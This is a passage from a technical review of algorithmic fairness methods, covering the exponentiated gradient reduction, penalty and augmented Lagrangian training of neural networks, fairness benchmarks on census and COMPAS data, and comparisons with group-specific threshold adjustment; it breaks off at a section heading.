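where the violation is the excess over the slack. With ν = 0.01 and B = 10, the error is within 2 points of the best possible, but a group's approval rate may be 10.2 points further from the overall rate than the slack allows. Raising B to 100 reduces this to about 1 point. However, the number of rounds that the proof requires grows with the square of B, from about 26 million to 2.6 billion for parity between two groups. Nobody runs the algorithm for that long. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tried limits of between 50 and 150 rounds and found that the results hardly changed.

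Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of people in each average, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups. The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the best possible classifier in every round. Real learners don't, because the weighted error, like a selection rate, changes in jumps and is hard to minimise directly. Logistic regression, for instance, minimises a smooth surrogate instead. The method therefore still relies on surrogates to train the classifier, but not to measure the constraint, which is a real advantage because the penalties respond to the true gap.

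### What grid search gives up

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler version that produces a single fixed classifier. With two groups, demographic parity requires setting only one number, the penalty for approvals in one group, because the groups' relative sizes then determine the reward for approvals in the other. A developer can try a range of penalties, train one classifier for each and pick the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

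This search fails in the loan example because every charge between −1 and 1 produces the classifier with the 20-point gap, and every charge outside that range produces a gap of 100 points. Real data offer many more classifiers in between, but there is still no guarantee that one of them has the desired gap. The search also becomes unmanageable as the number of groups grows. With four groups, demographic parity needs three charges and equalised odds needs six, so trying ten values of each charge would mean training a thousand classifiers for demographic parity and a million for equalised odds.

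### The original experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and with boosted decision trees, which build up a prediction from many small trees. They used three-quarters of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The datasets were:

- Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and again with four groups defined by sex and race
- COMPAS, with 7,918 Black and white defendants
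- records of 20,649 Black and white law students, to predict who passes the bar exam
- a Dutch census with 60,420 people, to predict who has a prestigious occupation, with sex as the protected attribute

They compared the method with unconstrained training, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, and two kinds of pre-processing, reweighting and relabelling. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts so that group and outcome are no longer related. Relabelling changes the recorded outcomes of people close to the decision boundary.

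Almost every method greatly reduced the gap on test data with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census data, where error rose the most in relative terms. Exponentiated gradient always matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left a substantial gap, and relabelling often produced both a larger gap and more errors than necessary. Post-processing made the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors than exponentiated gradient made at a similar gap. Grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data, but did almost as well as exponentiated gradient on the test data.

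Unlike post-processing, the reductions method doesn't need the protected attribute when the bank makes a decision. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this advantage, because they gave the attribute to every method as an input to make the comparison fair. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy the method loses without it. The loss may be large, as it was when Zafar and colleagues removed race from their model of police stops.

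### True rates for the prices, surrogates for the gradients

Retraining a classifier from scratch in every round is practical for logistic regression but takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. Such networks learn by small gradient steps, and a true rate has no useful gradient. Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the learner needs a gradient, because its updates depend on how the constraint responds to small changes in the model. The opponent needs only the size of the violation, which can be found by counting.

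They therefore gave the players different versions of the constraint. The learner takes gradient steps using a smooth surrogate, while the opponent sets the penalty weights from the true rates. In the previous section's eight-person example, the surrogate was zero even though the true gap was 50 points. Penalty weights based on the true rates keep rising in such a case.

The change complicates the theory, because one player's loss no longer equals the other's gain. Cotter and colleagues still prove that their algorithm finds a mixture that approximately meets the true constraints. Their accuracy guarantee is weaker, since it compares the mixture only with models that meet the surrogate constraints, which are stricter. In a follow-up, *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), the learner uses the training set and the opponent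 measures violations on a separate validation set. The opponent therefore still heavily penalizes a model that meets the limit only by fitting quirks of the training set.

A mixture of hundreds of models is awkward to store and inspect. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, proved that m + 1 models are enough when there are m constraints. A standard optimisation program finds them by choosing the probabilities that give the lowest average error while keeping the average violations within the limits. (Augmented Lagrangian methods, which the next section covers, look for a single network instead.)

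Cotter and colleagues also advise, from experience, on which constraints to set. They prefer limits on differences to limits on ratios, because a ratio limit can reward a model for making more errors. If no group's false positive rate may exceed 125% of the overall rate, for example, the model can loosen the limit by making more false positives overall. They warn that requiring equal results can produce a useless model when one group is much harder to classify. Setting a minimum accuracy for every group avoids this. Another of their constraints requires the new model to approve each group at least as often as the model it replaces, which rules out the levelling down that a plain parity constraint allows.

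### The same file, a different answer

A randomised classifier can approve one applicant and refuse another whose file is identical, and the same person might get a different answer by applying twice. A bank could hardly explain to the refused applicant that the decision depended on which model was drawn at random. In the loan example, every qualified applicant in A has a one in six chance of refusal, and every unqualified applicant in B has a one in six chance of a loan. Together they make up 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants.

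This objection applies even to a small mixture. The two models in the example disagree about 60% of the applicants. A bank could stop people from trying again by drawing a model once for each person and storing the result, but two people with identical files could still get different answers.

A better reply is that fixed rules can be arbitrary too. If a bank may approve only 400 of 500 equally qualified people, choosing by application number is no more principled than a lottery, which at least gives everyone the same chance. Other methods also involve randomness. The usual post-processing method for equalised odds changes some decisions at random, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* found that models trained on the same COMPAS data can differ widely in their error rates by group.

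The most practical reply is to use a fixed classifier and accept a slightly worse result. Agarwal and colleagues say that this is sometimes preferable, and in their tests grid search did only slightly worse on new data. Cotter and colleagues also tested fixed versions of their models, though these came without guarantees. For loans or medical treatment, a fixed model seems the right default when it comes close to the required gap. The case for a mixture is stronger when the features are coarse, because many people then have identical features and a fixed rule has to give them all the same decision.

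### New tests of the algorithm in 2026

Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extended the algorithm to predictions with more than two classes and to several fairness definitions at once. They also reran the original algorithm with logistic regression on three two-class datasets, splitting each dataset into ten parts and testing on each part in turn. The table gives their averages for Adult and COMPAS, with gaps in percentage points. Rows marked "both" are for the new version, which combines the parity and equalised odds constraints.

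| Data and constraint | Selection gap | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 18.5 | 14.0 | 83.6% |
| Adult, parity | 1.8 | 26.9 | 81.7% |
| Adult, equalised odds | 9.5 | 4.2 | 82.2% |
| Adult, both | 7.7 | 11.9 | 82.9% |
| COMPAS, none | 17.4 | 10.2 | 67.5% |
| COMPAS, parity | 4.1 | 6.1 | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, equalised odds | 4.7 | 3.2 | 66.7% |
| COMPAS, both | 6.3 | 3.8 | 67.0% |

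The algorithm narrowed the gap that each constraint targeted. On Adult, parity training removed nine-tenths of the selection gap and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, about a quarter of the model's advantage over predicting a low income for everyone. It also nearly doubled the equal opportunity gap, a side effect already seen in the loan example. On COMPAS, each constraint narrowed both gaps and lowered accuracy by about one point or less.

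The combined constraint is a compromise, because a useful model can't meet both definitions exactly when base rates differ. On both datasets, it was slightly more accurate than either single constraint, which suggests that it enforced each less strictly. The third dataset, German Credit, adds little, because its 1,000 records gave very noisy results and its sex attribute is defective.

The seven multi-class datasets make the method look better than the evidence warrants. Boubekraoui and colleagues report smaller gaps in most cases, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. On the wine dataset, where the protected attribute is the type of wine, one version cut the selection gap from 11.5 points to 2.4 while accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.4%. But always predicting the most common quality grade would be right 45.3% of the time, so the original model had learned almost nothing and had little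 accuracy to lose. The result for law school admissions is more persuasive. The selection gap between men and women fell from 8.3 points to 1.8, and accuracy rose from 66.6% to 67.3%. On data about crime in American communities, the parity version halved the gap from 38 points to 19, but accuracy fell from 47% to 34%.

The extra computation was modest. On a laptop, training took about 10 seconds with either constraint alone and 6 seconds with both, compared with 2 seconds for plain logistic regression.

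Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested the method under harder conditions, on artificial records made with differential privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^b, where b is the privacy budget. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding random noise. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of about 5%, while a budget of 20 allows a factor of almost 500 million and so guarantees very little.

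The experiments used Adult, COMPAS, the folktables income task for Utah, and a simulated dataset with built-in bias. For each of 12 budgets from 0.05 to 20, the researchers generated artificial records from the real training data, trained three types of classifier with and without fairness methods, and tested the classifiers on real people's records. They repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

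Exponentiated gradient modestly narrowed the selection and equal opportunity gaps on all four datasets, and accuracy stayed close to that of unconstrained training on the same artificial records. The gaps generally stayed wider than when the algorithm trained on real data. A likely reason is that the algorithm meets its constraint on the artificial records, which differ from the real people in the test. Grid search usually gave about the same results as no fairness method, and its occasional improvements did not carry over to other datasets.

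Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined prediction quality and the size of the gap into one score. On that score, the better of two post-processing methods beat the better of exponentiated gradient and grid search in 79% of 11,088 comparisons, though its average advantage was only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Post-processing had used real records to adjust the decisions, but the ranking stayed the same when it had to use artificial ones. A later section compares both reductions algorithms with threshold adjustment on real census data, using some 11,000 models.

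Angelozzi and Arcolezi also tried 25 combinations of settings for each of the two algorithms to check whether poor settings had hurt the results. For exponentiated gradient, they varied the number of rounds and the stopping rule, and the results barely changed. But they kept the slack fixed, which determines how large a gap the algorithm allows, and a tighter limit might have helped.

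## Neural networks trained with penalties and with hard constraints

Because the reductions method is slow for large neural networks, researchers usually add a penalty to the training objective instead. *Fair Fairness Benchmark* (FFB; Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared seven in-processing methods with unconstrained training in 45,079 runs. All seven use penalties, not hard constraints.

### How the penalties work

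The network gives each person a score between 0 and 1. The simplest method, a gap penalty, changes the training objective to

average loss + c × |average score in A − average score in B|

This version aims at demographic parity. A version for equal opportunity averages scores only over people who truly have the outcome. Like the covariance constraint, the penalty can miss a large gap in decisions because it compares only average scores. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half scores 1.0. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero, but a bank with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all of A and half of B.

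The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares the whole spread of scores. It starts from a similarity function, which is 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With two groups, HSIC is proportional to

similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

where each term is an average over pairs of people. The terms cancel if scores have the same distribution in both groups. In the bank example, let two scores that differ by d have a similarity of e^(−(d/0.4)²). The average similarity is then 1 within A, 0.51 within B and 0.37 between the groups. The total is 0.77, so HSIC detects the difference that the gap penalty misses.

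Prejudice Remover penalises mutual information, a measure of how much a person's group reveals about the prediction:

Σ P(ŷ, a) × ln[P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) × P(a))]

The sum runs over every combination of decision and group, and it is zero if decision and group are independent. For two equally large groups, it is 0.021 when the approval rates are 50% and 30%, and 0.005 when they are 45% and 35%. Halving the gap removes three-quarters of the penalty, so each further reduction of the same size lowers the penalty by less.

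Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which is trained to predict each person's group from the first network's scores. The first network minimises its prediction loss minus a multiple of the adversary's loss, which favours scores that make the group harder to predict. A variant called LAFTR applies the same idea to the network's internal representation of each person, and also penalises the network if the person's original features can't be reconstructed from that representation.

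### Which datasets have a gap to close

Han and colleagues wanted a common test because earlier papers had prepared the same data in different ways. Reported accuracy on the Adult dataset differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers. They used a network with two layers of 256 units for all tabular data. They first trained it without a penalty, ten times per dataset, with new random splits and starting weights. The table gives some of the selection gaps in percentage points.

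| Dataset and task | Protected attribute | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | Sex | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| Folktables, income | Sex | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| COMPAS, re-arrest | Race | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| German Credit, credit risk | Age | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| Folktables, employment | Sex | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Folktables, moved house | Sex | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adult and the folktables income task have a stable gap, so they can show whether a method narrows it. On German Credit, the gap varies so much between runs that a method could seem to remove six points by luck. The task of predicting who moved house has almost no gap, so any method would look fair on it.

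Han and colleagues advise against using the employment task, and they are right when the measure is demographic parity. But the task is a good test of equalised odds. Its equalised odds gap by sex was 10.8 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, and nearly all of the gap came from false positives.

### Which penalties worked

HSIC gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness, mainly because of its results on tabular data. It did less well on images. For most methods, developers could control the gap by adjusting the penalty weight. A larger weight narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy.

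Unlike the other methods, adversarial training showed no consistent relation between accuracy and the gap, and changing the weight had no predictable effect. Han and colleagues attribute this to instability in the method but did not test the cause. One plausible explanation is that the adversary changes during training, so the same weight can produce a strong penalty in one run and a weak one in another. However, LAFTR also uses an adversary, and its gaps were the steadiest of all the methods during training.

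In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues tested adversarial training in face recognition. Their original network identified 94.1% of men and 89.5% of women correctly, a gap of 4.6 points. They then trained it to hide the sex of the people in the photographs from an adversary. When they altered the features of men, the gap fell to 1.8 points, but accuracy dropped for both groups, to 87.7% for men and 85.9% for women. When they altered the features of women instead, the gap grew to 8.4 points. The adversary ended up guessing the same sex for everyone in both cases, so hiding sex from it did not guarantee a smaller gap.

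In the benchmark, fairness gaps also fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data. Han and colleagues got steadier gaps by training until the step size was very small. A developer who stops earlier may do so when the gap happens to be narrow.

### When no penalty weight gives the desired gap

Changing a penalty's weight can adjust the gap, but it doesn't let a developer choose the size of the gap in advance. Han and colleagues tried 14 weights between 0.2 and 4 for the gap penalties and 15 between 50 and 1,000 for HSIC. A bank could not work out from these numbers which weight would bring its own gap down to five points.

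Ramirez and colleagues show that sometimes no weight will do, using an example with one variable x between 0 and π/2. The aim is to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, say 0.6. The best permitted point has sin(x) = 0.6 and cos(x) = 0.8. A penalty turns the problem into minimising

cos(x) + c × sin(x)

For any weight below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any weight above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin(x) is well below the limit but cos(x) has its worst possible value. At a weight of exactly 1, the two ends tie. No weight puts the minimum between them, because the curve of sin(x) against cos(x) bulges away from the origin.

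This is consistent with the benchmark, because whether a penalty can reach a particular gap depends on the shape of the trade-off and the form of the penalty. In the first section's loan example, a penalty of c × gap could only leave the whole gap or close it. With a penalty of c × gap², the penalized loss is lowest at a gap of 0.25/c once c is above 1.25, so a weight of 2.5 gives exactly 10 points. However, a developer needs to know the trade-off before training to pick the right weight. Squaring also doesn't help in the sine example.

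Lagrangian methods instead learn the penalty weight during training, as the reductions method does. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They first tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. With the 14 smallest, the average stayed between about 50% and 54%, and with the other six it rose to 75% or more. The Lagrangian method requires choosing a step size for changing the weight, but 15 of the same 20 values, used as step sizes, brought the average to 70%. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalised model that met the requirement most closely.

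According to the paper, a weight between 1 and 2.15 might have worked. The result is therefore about how hard it is to find a suitable weight, and a patient developer could find one by repeatedly halving the range. In another example, which required removing half of a network's connections, that search took seven training runs. Learning the weight added only 2% to 5% to the time of a single run.

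### The augmented Lagrangian method, step by step

The basic Lagrangian method fails on the sine example too, because it never settles. One remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term:

F(θ) + y × C(θ) + (ρ/2) × C(θ)²

F is the average loss, y is the weight that the method learns and ρ is a fixed number. C measures by how much the model misses the constraint. For a limit of 0.005 on a group difference, it is

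C = difference − 0.005 + s

where s is an extra variable that cannot be negative. It takes up any unused room, so C can be zero whenever the model is within the limit. The squared term dampens the swings that occur when y rises too far, the difference overshoots and y has to fall again.

Kliachkin and colleagues used a smoothed version to train networks on census data. Each step goes as follows:

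1. Draw a small batch of people, with equal numbers from each group, and calculate C.
2. Add 0.05 × C to y.
3. Move the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the formula. The constraint now counts with weight y + ρC.
4. Move a second copy of the network halfway towards the current one.

The second copy provides the smoothing because the formula includes a small penalty for moving away from it, which limits the effect of any one unusual batch. On validation data, unconstrained training exceeded the limit by about 0.02. If the excess stays at that size, y grows by 0.001 per step and reaches 1 after a thousand steps. The method resets y to zero if it passes 10.

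Nobody has proved that this works for neural networks. The proof for the smoothed method applies only to linear constraints, and Kliachkin and colleagues found no algorithm whose guarantees cover their problem.

The switching subgradient method has no weight to learn. At each step, it estimates the constraint on a batch of people. If the excess is below a small tolerance, the method takes a step that reduces the average loss and ignores the constraint. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the excess and ignores the average loss. The tolerance starts at 0.01 and shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so it is 0.001 by the hundredth step. The final network is a random draw from those saved along the way. (A subgradient is a substitute for the gradient at points where a function has a kink, as the functions inside most neural networks do.)

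### The test on Oklahoma census data

Kliachkin and colleagues used the folktables income task for Oklahoma, which has records of 17,917 people. They compared white people, of whom 30.8% earned more than $50,000, with everyone else, of whom 20.7% did. The network had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and race was not one of its inputs. The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average losses to 0.005. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times and tested it on 1,792 people. The table gives the average results from the final version of the paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

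| Training | Parity measure | Equalised odds measure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Penalty on accuracy difference | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

(Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that reduces both the loss and any excess over the limit.)

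The smoothed augmented Lagrangian did best, cutting the parity measure by 15% and the equalised odds measure by 30%, while error rose by 1.4 percentage points. Predicting a low income for everyone would be wrong for at most 31% of people, so the constraint removed at least a seventh of the network's advantage over that rule. This is a modest gain in fairness for a noticeable loss of accuracy. The penalty, from a software library called Fairret, improved fairness less but barely raised the error.

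The proportional changes are safer to use than the figures themselves. The paper's formula defines the parity measure for two groups as half the gap in selection rates, so 0.098 would mean a gap of almost 20 percentage points, twice the gap in actual incomes. By the same formula, an equalised odds measure of 0.155 would mean that the gaps in true and false positive rates add up to 62 percentage points, which is hard to believe. The software probably calculates something closer to the gap itself.

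The table above leaves out the plain augmented Lagrangian, without smoothing, because its published test results look wrong. Its sufficiency measure is 0.221 on the test data, while every other method scores between 0.046 and 0.066. Sufficiency measures whether people who receive the same prediction turn out to have the outcome equally often in each group, and lower is better. On the training data, the same method scored 0.057. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gives exactly the same test figures for this method's parity, equalised odds, error and sufficiency, although the figures for every other method changed between versions. The row seems to be left over from the earlier experiment. If so, its parity measure of 0.058, the best of any method, doesn't belong in the comparison either.

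The switching method also ranked differently in the first version, where it lowered the parity measure from 0.097 to 0.080 and the equalised odds measure from 0.176 to 0.144. In the final version, it did slightly worse than unconstrained training on both measures, though by less than its variation between runs. The researchers had changed its step sizes and tolerance between versions, so its results depend heavily on settings unrelated to fairness.

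### Equal losses, unchanged decisions

In training, the switching method met the limit on the loss difference better than any other method but reduced the average loss the least. In the tuning runs, its loss was 0.567, compared with 0.406 for unconstrained training. A network that gives everyone a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. These results suggest that the method's settings favoured the constraint over the average loss, whereas the paper attributes its poor result to settings that favoured the average loss.

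A network can nearly equalise two groups' average losses without changing any decisions. Suppose it is wrong about 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and gives everyone a score of either 0.9 or 0.1. A correct prediction then has a loss of 0.11 and a wrong one a loss of 2.30. If every 0.9 becomes 0.55 and every 0.1 becomes 0.45, everyone stays on the same side of the cut-off, but the losses change to 0.60 for a correct prediction and 0.80 for a wrong one.

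| Scores | Average loss in A | Average loss in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The difference in loss has nearly vanished because the network has become less certain about everyone. Something like this probably happened in Oklahoma, since Kliachkin and colleagues report that the switching method's scores cluster in the middle of the range. The constraint was on loss, while the results table lists selection and error rates.

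Limiting a steep surrogate of the selection rate, as Khatti and colleagues did, would prevent this particular way around the constraint. They also suggest calculating such a constraint on only part of the training data to reduce computation.

### The case for penalties

The Oklahoma comparison was uneven because the penalty targeted differences in accuracy, while the constraint targeted differences in loss. Kliachkin and colleagues gave both the same target in a second experiment, which used income data for Virginia and five groups defined by marital status. Each group's loss could differ by at most 0.05 from the average of the five. The table shows results on validation data.

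| Training | Average loss | Largest excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty, weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty, weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.530 | 0.000 |

With a weight of 0.4, the penalty essentially met the limit and had a lower loss than the augmented Lagrangian. The augmented Lagrangian was easier to use because all four tested settings met the limit, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542, while a penalty weight of 0.3 missed it by a wide margin. On test data, the penalised network eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people, but Kliachkin and colleagues judge its overall performance comparable to that of the constrained methods.

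Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty with moderate tuning is often good enough. A penalty also works with standard training software, whereas a constrained method may need extra settings to stop it from oscillating. Some measures of fairness are only proxies for what people care about and have no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable, so a strict limit on one would suggest more precision than the measure has.

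They reply that none of this helps when a requirement is not negotiable. That seems right, but only if the constraint applies to the same quantity as the requirement. A bank that must keep its selection ratio above 0.8 gains little from a strict limit on a difference in loss. A researcher who wants to map the whole Pareto frontier has to train many models anyway, so using a range of penalty weights is reasonable. Constraints also have the practical advantage that developers can spot a limit that is probably impossible to meet during training, because the learned weight never stops growing.

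### Gaps that return on new data

A very flexible network can fit its training data almost perfectly. It then makes almost no errors on that data in any group, so a penalty on the gap in errors between groups has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only when the network classifies people who weren't in the training data.

Cherepanova and colleagues studied this with large networks, using 223,413 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. The table gives the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

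| Training | Training images | About 45,000 held-out images | 234 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Parity ratio penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude from the last column that penalties can make a network less fair on new data. With only 234 images, those differences could easily be due to chance. The larger held-out set is better evidence, and there the gap was small with or without a penalty. The X-ray results therefore support only the weaker conclusion that the penalties made little difference to fairness.

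Their results on faces are stronger. They trained a network to separate women's faces from one another more widely, to raise its accuracy for women, which was lower than for men. This seemed to work on new photographs of people from the training set, where the gap between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. But on photographs of 1,000 people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, as accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7% for women and from 94.9% to 93.8% for men.

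They also tried calculating the penalty on held-out images, but this did not help, probably because the network learned to fit those images too. Cotter and colleagues' method gives a network less opportunity to fit the held-out data because it uses that data only to set the penalty weights.

Narrowing one gap can also widen another. The equal loss penalty cut the difference in AUC between men and women for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016, but widened the differences between age groups. One crude method did work on faces, where swapping the identity labels of 30% of the men's photographs with those of other men raised accuracy for women by 0.8 points and narrowed the gap from 4.6 points to 3. On X-rays, the same method gave erratic results and lowered AUC.

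*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the same problem using several penalties from the Fair Fairness Benchmark. On COMPAS, the fairness gap was larger on test data than on training data for every method, especially with few training examples. Some penalties doubled the difference between the test and training gaps compared with unconstrained training.

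Laakom and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to draw half of every training batch from each group. About one in five people in the COMPAS data is a woman, so a random batch of 32 contains about six women, and a gap estimated from so few is mostly noise. A balanced batch of the same size contains 16. The table gives the gap between men and women on test data, in percentage points, after training on 2,500 people. This gap is calculated from the network's outputs and can differ from the gap in final decisions.

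| Penalty | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 13.6 | 12.6 |

Laakom and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, which is true here of the gap penalty and HSIC. But Prejudice Remover hardly benefited, and with 250 training examples, balanced batches only reduced the gap penalty's result from 5.6 points to 4.2. The comparison also lists gaps without accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost in reducing them. Still, balanced batches are easy to try, and they helped every method at every sample size.

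Another approach is to enforce the limit directly on predictions for new people. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a final network layer that adjusts the outputs for each batch of people until the difference between the group averages is within the limit. The layer works both during training and when the network is in use, so meeting the limit doesn't depend on whether a pattern in the training data holds for new people. A second version allows individual batches to exceed the limit as long as the total stays within it over time.

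The guarantee covers average outputs, which in classification are only a proxy for selection rates. Enforcing it also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. Because the adjustment depends on the batch, an applicant's score can change with the other applications the bank processes at the same time.

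## Eleven thousand census models compared with threshold adjustment

Threshold adjustment sets a separate cut-off for each group after ordinary training. It takes seconds and works with any model that produces scores, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it performs better. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared five such methods with threshold adjustment. They trained 11,000 models, 10,000 of them on census data, and none clearly beat separate cut-offs applied to the most accurate scores.

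### How separate cut-offs equalise error rates

Each cut-off gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Lowering the cut-off raises both, because it lets in more people who would repay and more who would default. The group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots all these pairs, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. The better the scores separate people who would repay from those who would default, the higher the curve.

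Equal opportunity only requires the groups to be at the same height on their curves, so one cut-off per group is enough. Equalised odds requires them to be at the same point, and the curves may meet only at the corners, where the bank approves nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by assigning cut-offs at random. If the bank applies one cut-off to a random half of a group and another to the rest, the group's rates fall halfway between those the two cut-offs would give. By varying the odds and the cut-offs, the bank can give the group any pair of rates between its curve and the diagonal, which represents pure guessing. The best pairs available to both groups are on whichever curve is lower, so the less accurate scores of one group limit how accurate the bank's decisions can be for the other.

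Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default, and the model sorts them into three bands.

| Score band | A: repay / default | B: repay / default |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 / 20 | 65 / 20 |
| Middle | 15 / 20 | 15 / 24 |
| Low | 5 / 60 | 20 / 56 |

Without a fairness requirement, the bank approves only applicants in the high band, because defaulters outnumber repayers in the other two. The next table shows the most accurate rule under each requirement.

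| Requirement | True positive rate in A / B | False positive rate in A / B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 65% | 20% / 20% | 23.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 80% / 80% | 20% / 44% | 26.0% |
| Equalised odds, no slack | 65% / 65% | 20% / 20% | 27.5% |
| Equalised odds, 10 points of slack | 80% / 70% | 20% / 28% | 24.5% |

To meet equal opportunity, the bank also approves the middle band in B. To meet exact equalised odds, it has to make worse decisions about A, applying the usual cut-off to 75% of A's applicants, refusing 20% and approving 5% regardless of score. On balance, 15 good borrowers in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one, which is levelling down. With 10 points of slack, the bank leaves A alone and approves a random third of the middle band in B. The looser requirement is arguably the better policy here, since it helps B without harming A.

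Popular software offered only the exact version, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program for the version with slack r:

minimise (share who default) × FPR + (share who repay) × (1 − TPR)

subject to |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r and |FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r for every pair of groups

FPR and TPR without a subscript are the rates among all applicants. Each group's pair of rates must lie in the area achievable from its curve. That area is a polygon, so every condition is linear and a standard solver finds the best answer in seconds.

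For demographic parity there is a formula. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, showed that the most accurate cut-offs on the probability of repayment are

1/2 + t / (2p) for the group with the higher approval rate

1/2 − t / (2p) for the other group

where p is the group's share of all applicants and t is just large enough to bring the gap within the slack. If A makes up 80% of applicants, B makes up 20% and t is 0.08, the cut-off rises from 50% to 55% in A and falls from 50% to 30% in B. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because each changed decision there shifts the group's approval rate by more. With two groups of equal size, these are the same cut-offs that the reductions method reaches when its learner knows each person's group.

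### Two errors in earlier comparisons

According to Cruz and Hardt, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on threshold adjustment since 2016, but many of the comparisons were unsound. Suppose a new method built on boosted trees reaches 80% accuracy with a 5-point gap, while threshold adjustment on a logistic regression reaches 77% with no gap. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fairness method, because boosted trees may predict better than logistic regression with or without a constraint, and a 5-point gap is easier to achieve than none.

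The linear program removes the difference in slack, because it can allow threshold adjustment the same 5 points. To deal with the difference in base models, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing", which roughly reverses threshold adjustment. They take a model trained for fairness, ignore its fairness requirement and choose the group cut-offs that make its predictions as accurate as possible. This recovers the unconstrained model implicit in the fair one. A researcher can then compare two methods by the quality of their scores alone, or adjust both to the same gap.

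The experiment had four ordinary types of model: boosted trees, random forests (which average many separately grown trees), neural networks and logistic regression. Cruz and Hardt combined them with five fairness methods:

- learned fair representations, which re-encode people's features to hide their group
- the correlation remover, which strips out the features' correlation with group membership
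- exponentiated gradient
- grid search
- FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with constraints built into training

The first three methods work with all four model types, grid search works with three, and FairGBM works only with boosted trees. With the four unconstrained versions, this makes 20 pairings. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models of each pairing, with randomly chosen settings, so every test involved 1,000 models. They ran two tests on each of the five national folktables tasks, one with four racial groups and one with only Black and white people. The eleventh test used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), with 49,075 records, to predict who uses medical services heavily.

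In each test, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on a validation set and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then adjusted that model's cut-offs for every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with the original 1,000 models on separate test data. The gap was the largest difference between any two groups in either true or false positive rate.

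### What the comparison found

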